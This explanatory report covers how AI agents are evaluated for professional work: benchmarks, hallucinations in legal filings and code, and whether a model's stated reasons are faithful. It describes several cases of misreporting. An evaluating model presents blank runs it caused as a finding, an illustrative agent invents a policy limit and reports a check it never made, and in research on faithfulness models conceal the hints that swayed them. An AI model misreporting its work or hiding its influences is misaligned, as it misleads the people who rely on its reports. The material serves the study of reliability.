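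Part of the progress in calibration on the dashboard also appears to come from higher accuracy. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so its score rises when it makes fewer mistakes. The agent with 80.0% accuracy has a calibration score of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.81, almost exactly what it would get by claiming certainty every time. The agent with the highest overall reliability is right on only 74.6% of tasks, but it has a calibration score of 0.93 and a discrimination score of 0.75, so its confidence does help distinguish the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong.

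The overall score rises from 0.69 for the least reliable agent to 0.87 for the most reliable. Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the difference. Consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.82, and robustness, already at 0.92, had little room to improve. A bank that wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to a person should ask the vendor for the discrimination score on cases like its own, because good calibration alone doesn't show which cases to pass on.

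The study is narrow, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. They used one harness per benchmark and an LLM judge to score safety violations, and neither benchmark contains anything like a prescription or a legal brief. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

### Tests of professional work

Other researchers have built tests from the work of particular professions. Their tasks are closer to what a law firm or a bank would delegate, but most of the tests report only how often an agent succeeds.

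*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test, with 1,490 tasks from 55 industries. More than 250 experts helped build it and submitted projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. An agent works on a virtual computer with the profession's usual software, and in most cases a program compares the result with a hidden reference. In the June 2026 paper, the best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks and none of the hardest group. The researchers also classified the failures of one weaker agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. In about three-quarters of them, it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, so it probably lacked knowledge of the field more than the ability to operate a computer.

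Scores have risen quickly since then. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 38.2% on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 147 of the public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which uses a revised set of 122 tasks, with 45.9% in November 2026.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) is a more specialized test. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, 160 for each profession, which are set in 33 simulated workplaces with their own files and software. The agent typically has to produce a financial analysis or a legal memo. According to *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), a run passes only if a strict grader accepts the document against criteria that the agent cannot see. In September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the leaderboard on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5% (± 4.7 points). Mercor has revised the tasks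 since January, so this score may not be comparable with the first results.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects drawn from the platform Upwork. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, gives it as an example of a test that relies on experts, who judge whether a professional client would accept the work. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026.

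Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was evaluating other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the summary might have believed it. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of these newer models, nor any of the four others tested, met the standard for employees.

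GDPx is another difficult test, with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in November with a score of 19.3%.

| Test | Tasks | What counts | Best score in 2026 | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 480 in banking, consulting and law | An LLM judge accepts the whole document | 75.5% (September) | Mercor |
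| Epoch AI's own work | 11 in research and communication | Share of an employee's criteria met | 65% (October) | Hong and colleagues |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 from 55 industries | A program finds the whole task complete | 45.9% (November) | Snorkel AI |
| GDPx | 206 in 11 demanding fields | Full completion in some fields, partial credit in others | 19.3% (November) | Kan and colleagues |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Experts find the work acceptable | 16.1% (July) | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |

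### Why the scores differ so much

In the autumn of 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents, 43.4% on Agents' Last Exam v1.1 and 12% on GDPx, so an accurately quoted score can make the same model look strong or weak depending on the benchmark.

Part of the difference comes from partial credit. Gemini 4 Carbon fully completed 45.9% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam v1.1, but its average score is 77.4% when unfinished work earns credit. Partial credit can also change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol completes slightly more tasks than MiniMax M3.1 Flash (30.3% against 29.5%), but MiniMax scores about ten points higher with partial credit.

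Partial credit is a reasonable measure of how much an agent helps a lawyer who will rework the draft anyway, but if the agent files the document itself, only full completion counts. Hong and colleagues point out that every output in Epoch's test would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it, and somebody still has to find the faults. Agents' Last Exam often combines the two approaches. For example, a program for a milling machine scores zero if it would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the rest of it is.

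Strict grading can also go too far. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* uses ThinkingBox-Bench, a test of customer and employee support that fails a correct decision if the agent records it with a nonstandard value in a database field. This seems harsh if a person will read the record, but it is probably right if another program will, as with the automatic e-mail reply that stayed on because an agent had stored text instead of a yes or no.

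The choice of tasks matters at least as much. When the public set of Agents' Last Exam changed, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 38.2% to 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 34.2% to 42.6%, although the models and harnesses stayed the same. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind GDPx, wanted a test with plenty of room for improvement and left out fields such as government and real estate. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so Epoch's score leaves out one of the tasks that agents do best.

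How easily a task can be checked also affects whether it gets into a test. Sun and colleagues reject any task that can be graded only by asking a model to judge the result. That makes the scores more trustworthy, but it favors the kind of work at which Wei would expect AI to improve fastest. Only 2 of the 122 tasks in version 1.1 involve legal work. In one of them, the agent calculates fees from a billing register, so a law firm can learn little from the 45.9% about how well an agent argues a case. The test has 19 tasks in health and medicine, but the published example is a survival analysis of cancer data, which involves no contact with a patient.

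Public tasks also become less informative with age, because their answers can spread online and models can train on them. Mercor added 100 new questions to BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web. GPT-6 Sol scored 89.4% on the original and 63.2% on the extended version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored lower than GPT-6 Sol on the original but higher on the extended version, at 73.0%. Leaked answers may not explain the whole drop, because Mercor's questions may also be harder. Even so, a high score on old public questions may not carry over to a hospital's own questions.

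Refusals also complicate the comparison. Some models decline certain biology or cybersecurity tasks for safety reasons, and the main GDPx ranking counts these refusals as failures. Kan and colleagues also published a ranking that leaves out the three fields most affected, and they consider both rankings defensible. A hospital might prefer to count refusals separately from wrong answers, since an agent that declines a case leaves it for a doctor, while a wrong answer may reach the patient.

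Graders also have weaknesses. A program is cheap and repeatable but can check only what somebody has specified. Experts can judge whether a report is good, but they cost so much that most tests using them are small. *ShellBench* (2026) describes GDPval, OpenAI's test covering 44 occupations, in which experts compare work by agents and professionals without knowing which is which. An LLM judge costs much less than an expert but makes mistakes, some of them systematic.

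The harness can also change a score. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 13.2% of the June tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor. On a Snorkel AI test of building financial models in spreadsheets, GPT-6 Astra scored 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

Some of the organizations that fund or run these tests have an interest in the results. Snorkel AI funds Agents' Last Exam, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley co-lead. Snorkel AI and Mercor both sell expert-made data to AI developers, so a test that today's models fail also helps advertise their products. OpenAI has the opposite interest when it tests its own models. The Princeton group received computing credits from OpenAI and Google. These interests don't make a score wrong, and outsiders can inspect the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Still, a result deserves more trust when groups with different interests find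 something similar.

These tests also rarely measure harm. *ShellBench* compares seven sets of professional tasks, including APEX-Agents and GDPval, and finds a safety component in only one. An agent could score well on the other six while reading files it should not open.

### Is reliability catching up?

Success rates on professional work are rising fast. The best result on the Remote Labor Index grew more than sixfold in nine months. The Princeton results show a much slower gain in reliability, but they only cover models up to mid-2026 and use different tasks, so the two are only roughly comparable.

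Some people expect better models to solve the problem, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this reasoning but consider it irrelevant for now, because agents are far from perfect and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

Their reply is stronger for benchmarks than for users. A benchmark designer replaces tasks that have become too easy, but a payroll department does much the same work every month. If its agent improves from 90% to 99.9% on each payslip, pass^8 rises from 43% to 99.2%, even if the remaining errors are random. On work that stays the same, better models may well remove most of the inconsistency. Epoch has already started to automate the chart-making task in its daily work.

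But organizations rarely limit an agent to routine work. Once it handles standard payslips well, someone will propose giving it severance agreements, where its accuracy may be back at 90%. The acceptable error rate also depends on whether someone reviews the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with 90% success may be a useful assistant when its work is reviewed and still be unfit to act alone.

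Benchmark designers could help settle the question by publishing pass^k for each new model. APEX-Agents reports pass^8, but Sun and colleagues could afford three runs for only some of the agents they tested. Each run of a task costs $3 to $10, so repetition is expensive for a benchmark with many models but much cheaper for a firm testing one agent on its own work.

### Testing an agent on one's own cases

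The following procedure adapts the Princeton method to a single organization:

1. Draw at least 100 cases at random from recent work, and add a separate group of rare or dangerous ones. Have two experts agree on the right result for each. Write down what counts as success and which errors would rule the agent out before anyone sees its answers, and keep the answer key out of its reach.
2. Test the complete system, with the same model, harness, tools and permissions as in real use, in a copy of the office's systems. Restore the copy before every run.
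3. Run each case at least five times and calculate average success, pass^5 and outcome consistency. Then look for something that the cases with constant failures have in common, such as the travel-agency bookings. If staff can recognize such cases in advance, they can keep them away from the agent.
4. Repeat the test with reworded requests, reordered data and occasional tool failures.
5. Ask the agent for its confidence after each run. If failures don't have clearly lower confidence than successes, do not use it to decide which cases a person should see.
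6. Record every broken rule and its severity, including those that did no damage, and keep them out of the averages.
7. Give some of the same cases to the people who do the work now, and have someone grade both sets without knowing who produced which.
8. Test again after every change to the model, the tools or the instructions, and from time to time with fresh cases.

At the prices Sun and colleagues report, running 100 long tasks five times each on leading models would cost between $1,500 and $5,000. The experts' time will probably cost more.

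A test of this size can show that an agent is unfit, but it can't show that serious errors are very rare. If none occur in n independent cases, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. With 100 cases, the rate could still be about 3%, and running the same case five times counts as only one independent case. The accounts department in the earlier example needed an agent that made no more than one wrong payment in 11,200. To confirm that rate, the department would have to check about 33,600 payments and find no errors. Until then, it will need to keep its $200 limit and its clerk.

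## Finding and preventing invented facts

An agent can pay the wrong amount because it misread a rule or because the model made the amount up. An invented figure usually looks just like a real one, so a person or program has to compare it with a source to catch the error. Each kind of comparison misses some errors.

### Why models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trace such errors to both stages of a model's training.

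In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The argument starts from a job that is easier than writing true statements, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can act as such a judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. Then test the judge on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

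share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges.

The exact version subtracts two terms. The first is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is only 1/364 for a birthday. The second measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. When both terms are small, a model that misjudges 10% of the mixture will write errors at least about 20% of the time, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

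Some facts, such as birthdays, are especially hard to judge because they follow no pattern, so learning a million of them doesn't help with the next one. For such facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about as high as the share that appeared only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that when many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably did not appear at all.

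Much of the information an office works with, such as a patient's dose or a tenant's deposit, follows no pattern that a model could rely on and probably never appeared in its training text. The agent has to read it from a record.

Hallucination isn't inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it used a list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Better models also avoid some errors. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

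Developers use the second stage, post-training, partly to reduce hallucinations. But they also want high benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

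### When "I don't know" is the better answer

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state how confident the model must be before it answers. With a threshold of t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The researchers print 2, apparently by mistake.) A model with probability p of being right can therefore expect

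p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points for answering, which is more than 0 only if p is above 0.75.

| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score for t = 0.75 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. For the other 30, one model responds "I don't know", and the other guesses, getting 6 right and 24 wrong. With no penalty for wrong answers, the guessing model scores 76 and the other scores 70. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, the guessing model scores 76 − 72 = 4, and the other still scores 70.

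A firm can work out its threshold from its costs. In the accounts department described earlier, a wrong payment costs $14,000 on average, after allowing for those that the checks catch. If a clerk could handle the payment correctly for $20, the agent should pay only when it is at least 99.86% likely to be right. This rule works only if the agent's confidence is lower on the payments it gets wrong, and the Princeton tests suggest that a firm can't assume this.

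### How a false belief spreads through an agent's work

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination in a coding agent as acting on a requirement that nobody set, or on a false assumption about the world. For example, an agent might delete all entries older than thirty days when nobody asked it to. The description also fits agents doing office work, such as the one that assumed a warehouse kept its damaged boards in a fridge.

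In a fictitious example, a policyholder reports a burst pipe, and the insurer's agent has to find out how much the policy covers. The scanned policy fails to load. Many policies of this type cover $25,000, so the agent assumes this one does too and writes 25,000 into the claim record with its next tool call. The field accepts any number, so the software reports success.

The next morning a second agent opens the claim. It reads the limit from the record, sees that the builder's quote of $18,000 is below it, and approves the repair. It then uses another tool call to send the policyholder a confirmation letter. According to the final report, the agent checked the quote against the policy, but the policy covers only $10,000.

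Before the first tool call, the false limit existed only in the model's text, and a request for the policy page would have exposed it. Once it is in the record, it looks the same as a figure a clerk copied from the policy, and a program that compares the letter with the record will find no mismatch. Krentsel and colleagues note that a hallucination gets through when the check relies on the same false assumption or has no test for it, and that adding reviewing agents can't remove this risk if they all work from the same incomplete documents.

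The insurer should therefore run its check before the agent first records a limit. Its software could reject any limit that comes without a document and page number, and then check that the remaining limits appear on the cited pages. The form also needs an "unknown" option. If the field is compulsory and accepts only numbers, an agent that can't open the policy must either stop or invent a number.

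### When every sentence is true and the decision still changes

An agent can also mislead without inventing anything. Financial firms often have one model summarize a long document before another model, or a person, makes a decision. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the summary changes the decision. They used 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss results, and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from S&P 100 companies. GPT-5.4-mini summarized each text to about 4% or 5% of its length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged the company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish (roughly sell, hold or buy).

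A model can change its answer even when it reads the same text twice, so the researchers measured this first. The table shows how often the decision differed from the one based on the original text.

| What the deciding model read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written with instructions to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
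| The better of two such summaries, chosen by an agent that checked them against the original | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Ordinary summaries thus changed about 25 more decisions per hundred filings than rereading did, and about 19 more per hundred calls. Klement (2026), in *Flippin’ heck*, an investment newsletter, reports how often decisions changed on a rerun only for Gemini, at about 11% and 9%, and attributes the changes to hallucination. But a model may move from hold to buy on a second reading without inventing any facts. Klement also describes the changes as switches between buy and sell, whereas Lee and colleagues count every change, including neutral to bullish.

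The summaries mostly left out context, such as caveats and comparisons. These facts made up 25% of the content of the filings but only 9% of the content of their summaries. Adding the missing context to summaries that had changed a decision restored the original decision in 37% of the cases involving filings, compared with 16% to 19% when the same number of random or routine facts was added. In one earnings call, Lockheed Martin's managers described a missile defense opportunity as not yet quantifiable and warned that older programs might still cause losses. A summary could mention the opportunity and omit both caveats without saying anything false.

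Lee and colleagues used small, cheap models as decision-makers, so human analysts might react differently, and stronger models might write better summaries. Lengthening the summaries to as many as 40 points did not solve the problem in their tests. Asking for caveats helped a good deal with filings, but the gain from the final check was too small to be statistically clear. The check is cheap, raising the cost per filing from about two cents to three. The researchers also tried it in a commercial forecasting product, which keeps the original document whenever a disagreement remains unresolved.

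To prevent invented figures, the instructions in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) limit the model to the files supplied for the given company and period. Every important number must be traceable to those files, and anything missing must appear as "not disclosed". A bank can check much of this automatically. But a memo could pass these checks and still lead to the wrong decision because it left out the sentence that explained the numbers.

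### Invented cases in court

Court filings provide the best public record of hallucinations in professional work, because judges publish their decisions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

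Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Usually, a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, but not every case involves a penalty. The database had 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the American entries in October. Of the 1,492 cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The AI tool is listed for only 117 of the lawyers' cases, and in roughly 30 to 40 of these it is a product sold to lawyers, so a firm that bans ChatGPT but trusts its legal research software would still be at risk of filing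 invented material.

Nobody knows how many court filings are AI-written, so these counts don't show how often such filings contain invented cases. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* gives a rate of one documented hallucination per 41,000 American court cases since 2023. The rate among AI-written filings must be higher, because many errors go unnoticed and the court cases counted include ones in which nobody used AI.

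Charlotin thinks hallucinations are not a major problem, and that better models and tools largely explain a recent decline. His database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) is more pessimistic. It cites a test in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

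Both could be right. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so the test is weak evidence about current models, and many lawyers now use tools that search real cases before answering. The quarterly decline may also have happened because lawyers are more careful, or because courts have not yet dealt with recent filings. The database can't distinguish between these explanations, but three quarters of decline are some evidence for Charlotin's view that technology can reduce the problem of invented cases.

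Some courts have made their penalties more severe. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the western United States fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. An Ontario lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, a Canadian record according to an expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). In England, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent that apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

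LLMs can invent evidence as well as cases. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing in which ChatGPT had made up police testimony. Checking that the cited precedents existed would not have caught this, so someone had to compare the filing with the trial record.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how the defendants in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* found false quotations from real precedents in the other side's brief. The responsible lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with AI without checking the citations, and filed a correction the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. According to Brinsa, he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200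 employees in using AI.

### How often do models hallucinate?

Measured hallucination rates depend on the questions, whether the model can search, and what the tester counts as a hallucination, so no single rate applies across law, medicine and finance.

The best-known test of legal research tools, by Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025), found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, although vendors had advertised some of the tools as hallucination-free. In an earlier study, general-purpose models without such tools hallucinated at least 58% of the time. The tools have changed since, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. They also cover more than invented cases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes the problem as incorrect or "misgrounded" answers, which include true statements cited to a source that doesn't support them.

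Newer tests found this subtler kind of error. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs and found that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments. The New York Times tested the AI answers that Google shows above its search results. Klement reports that they were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, so the newer model made about 40% fewer errors. But 56% of the correct answers had no source or one that did not support them.

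There is less public evidence from medicine, partly because a doctor who deletes a false sentence from a patient's notes leaves no public record comparable to a court decision. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports that even the most advanced models often cite the wrong papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), cited by Lee and colleagues, found that AI summaries of scientific studies often leave out details that limit how far the results apply. A doctor might then read that a drug is safe without learning that the trial included only adults under 65.

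The medical literature now contains invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections, including the biomedical archive PubMed Central. By a conservative estimate, 146,932 of the references from 2025 were hallucinated. An agent that consults real papers can therefore still pick up a reference to a study that doesn't exist.

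A hospital that wants to know its own error rate could record a sample of consultations, with the patients' consent, and have doctors compare the recordings with the agent's notes. The doctors should count invented statements and omissions separately, because a note that adds a cough the patient never mentioned may be less dangerous than one that leaves out chest pain.

### Invented software packages

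Models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, a close equivalent of the invented court case. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that anyone can download from a public registry, and most programs use them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that on average 24.7% of the Python packages they named didn't exist.

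That figure depends on what the researchers counted as invented. Python comes with built-in libraries that don't appear in the registry, and if the researchers had counted these as inventions, the rate would have been 32.3%. Tests of legal citations have the same weakness. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the measured hallucination rate depends on how complete the reference database is. A real judgment from a small county court may look invented because nobody has added it to the database.

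When a coding agent invents a package, the mistake usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But a word processor shows no error for an invented legal precedent, so the precedent stays in the brief until someone looks it up.

The exception is an invented name that somebody has registered. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), attackers can collect the package names that popular models invent most often and publish harmful code under them. The installation then succeeds, and the company runs the attacker's code. Checking that the package exists doesn't catch this, so *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as a hallucination if it was first registered after the model's training data ends, since the model can't have learned about it. A company can go further and let its agents install only packages from an approved list.

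A lawyer is better off than a programmer in this respect, because a fraudster can't easily add a fake judgment to the official court records. A case that appears there is almost certainly real, but the lawyer still has to work out whether it is the right one.

### What each remedy misses

The most common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds, so that the model doesn't have to answer from memory. In the package study, RAG lowered the share of invented packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. RAG doesn't help if the search misses the right document or the model misreads it. Kalai and colleagues add that a model that has learned to guess will still do so when a search finds nothing useful.

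Looking up every citation catches invented cases and costs very little. Hicks describes a free service from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that compares all citations in a document with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. The check must use a source other than the model. The lawyers in *Mata* got both the invented cases and the supposed proof that they existed from ChatGPT.

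Checking whether a source supports the claim takes much more work, and programs are not yet good at it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had five models look for them. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors but raised many false alarms, so its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures come from the same pooled results, about six in ten alarms were false. The agent needed about 15 steps per excerpt, and all the models had trouble with subtle errors.

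GPT-5 is now well over a year old, and newer models would probably do better. Even at GPT-5's level, such an agent could help a lawyer choose which citations to read first, but it missed 15.6% of errors, so relying on it to skip the rest would be unwise.

A firm can often prevent invented names, amounts and dates by having ordinary software fill them in. For example, the model drafts a letter with a placeholder for the outstanding balance, and the software inserts the number from the database. The model can still choose the wrong customer or request last month's balance instead of today's, and the software will also copy any false entry in the database. The insurer's $25,000 limit would have gone into the letter this way, without any hallucination at that step.

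An agent can also hand over cases when it is unsure. One way to detect uncertainty is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. This catches random guesses, like the three birthdays, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that it can miss consistent errors. A model that has learned an outdated dosage rule may give the same wrong dose every time. If the agent hands over too many cases, the clerks will have little time for each one.

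None of these methods reliably finds omissions, because they all start from what the agent wrote. To find what is missing, a reviewer or a second program has to start from the source, for example by listing the facts that might affect the decision and marking which of them appear in the summary. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a similar approach to summaries of witness testimony and shows the reader both missing and unsupported facts. This works best when the source is a single document. When the missing item could be any of millions of court decisions, only a new search will find it, and an expert has to judge which results matter.

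### One citation, checked step by step

Suppose a company is in a lawsuit before a federal court in Texas. The opposing lawyer cited a nonexistent case, admitted the mistake the same day and withdrew the citation. The company wants the court to fine that lawyer, and its agent drafts a motion that says, "A court must fine any lawyer who cites a nonexistent case, even if the mistake was honest." The agent cites *Mata v. Avianca* as its source and quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

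A lookup confirms within seconds that *Mata* is a real 2023 decision, and a text search finds the quotation word for word. A firm that checked only these two points would file the motion.

A junior lawyer then reads the decision and finds that it doesn't support the claim. The judge fined the lawyers because they had acted in bad faith, stood by the fake cases and made misleading statements to the court. The decision doesn't require a fine for an honest mistake. The agent corrects the sentence to "A court may fine lawyers who knowingly stand by nonexistent cases."

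A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, shows whether *Mata* is still good law. If it is, the sentence is now true and its source supports it, but it is irrelevant because the lawyer in Texas did not stand by anything. *Mata* also comes from a trial court in New York, which a court in Texas doesn't have to follow. Comparing the sentence with its source would reveal neither problem, because both depend on the facts of the company's own case.

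The motion also leaves out *Fletcher v. Experian*, a February 2026 decision by the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial courts in Texas. That court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more open. Checking the draft's citations can't reveal a missing case, so the junior lawyer has to search for recent decisions on the same question. After reading *Fletcher*, the company may well decide not to ask for a fine.

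## Getting reasons that an affected person, an auditor or a court can use

The company in Texas can judge its agent's motion by reading it. But a refused loan applicant needs the bank to explain the decision, and the bank must first find out the reasons for it.

"Explanation" can mean the record of what an agent did, the reasons it states, or the factors that caused its decision. A bank can have a complete record and a convincing stated reason without knowing what caused the agent's decision.

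### One refused loan

Suppose an electrician asks her bank for a $15,000 loan to buy a van. The bank's agent retrieves her credit report, reads three months of bank statements and searches the web for her employer, Harlow Electric. The search returns an article about layoffs at Harlow Electronics, a different company. The agent refuses the loan, and the letter gives the reason as her credit card balance, which is at 85% of the limit.

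The log records every tool call and its result. An auditor can use it to confirm that the agent opened the right credit report and stayed within its permissions. A developer can use it to find the step at which the wrong company got into the file. The electrician would notice the mix-up at once if she saw the log, but she gets only the letter. Nobody could tell from the log whether the article affected the decision.

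She can act on the stated reason by paying off part of the card and applying again. An auditor who compares the letter with the credit report will confirm that the balance is 85%, and the developer has no reason to look at the employer search.

To find the cause, the bank has to experiment. It reruns the decision 20 times on the original file, then changes the file and reruns the decision.

| Change to the file | Approvals in 20 runs |
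|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Card balance lowered to 30% of the limit | 1 |
| Article removed | 17 |
| Both | 20 |

The article was the main cause, and the card balance hardly mattered by itself. The electrician can now object that she works for another company, the auditor can report that the letter gave the wrong reason, and the developer can fix the search. The bank has to repeat each run because an agent may decide the same file differently each time. A real file also holds dozens of facts, too many to test in every combination, so the bank has to guess which ones to change.

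### Testing stated reasons with a planted hint

Researchers test faithfulness in a similar way, except that they add the influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint:

faithfulness = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all answers changed by the hint.

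If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, the score is 25%. In the other 30, a reader would see a plausible argument for C and no mention of the professor.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both long out of date. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found scores from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did.

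Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint, and found them in the reasoning that models write before answering in about 87.5% of cases, but in the answers in only 28.6%. A bank that drafts its letters from an agent's final answer could therefore leave out an influence that the agent's reasoning had mentioned. The scores are rough because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

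Agents get much of their information through tools, as with the article about Harlow Electronics, and this seems to make the problem worse. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models contested questions, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees. They added signs of the user's opinion, identically worded, to either the user's message or the result of a tool call. When an answer followed that opinion, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring it if the signs had come from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Instructing the models to name the source of relevant information narrowed this gap in only seven of them, and warning them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help.

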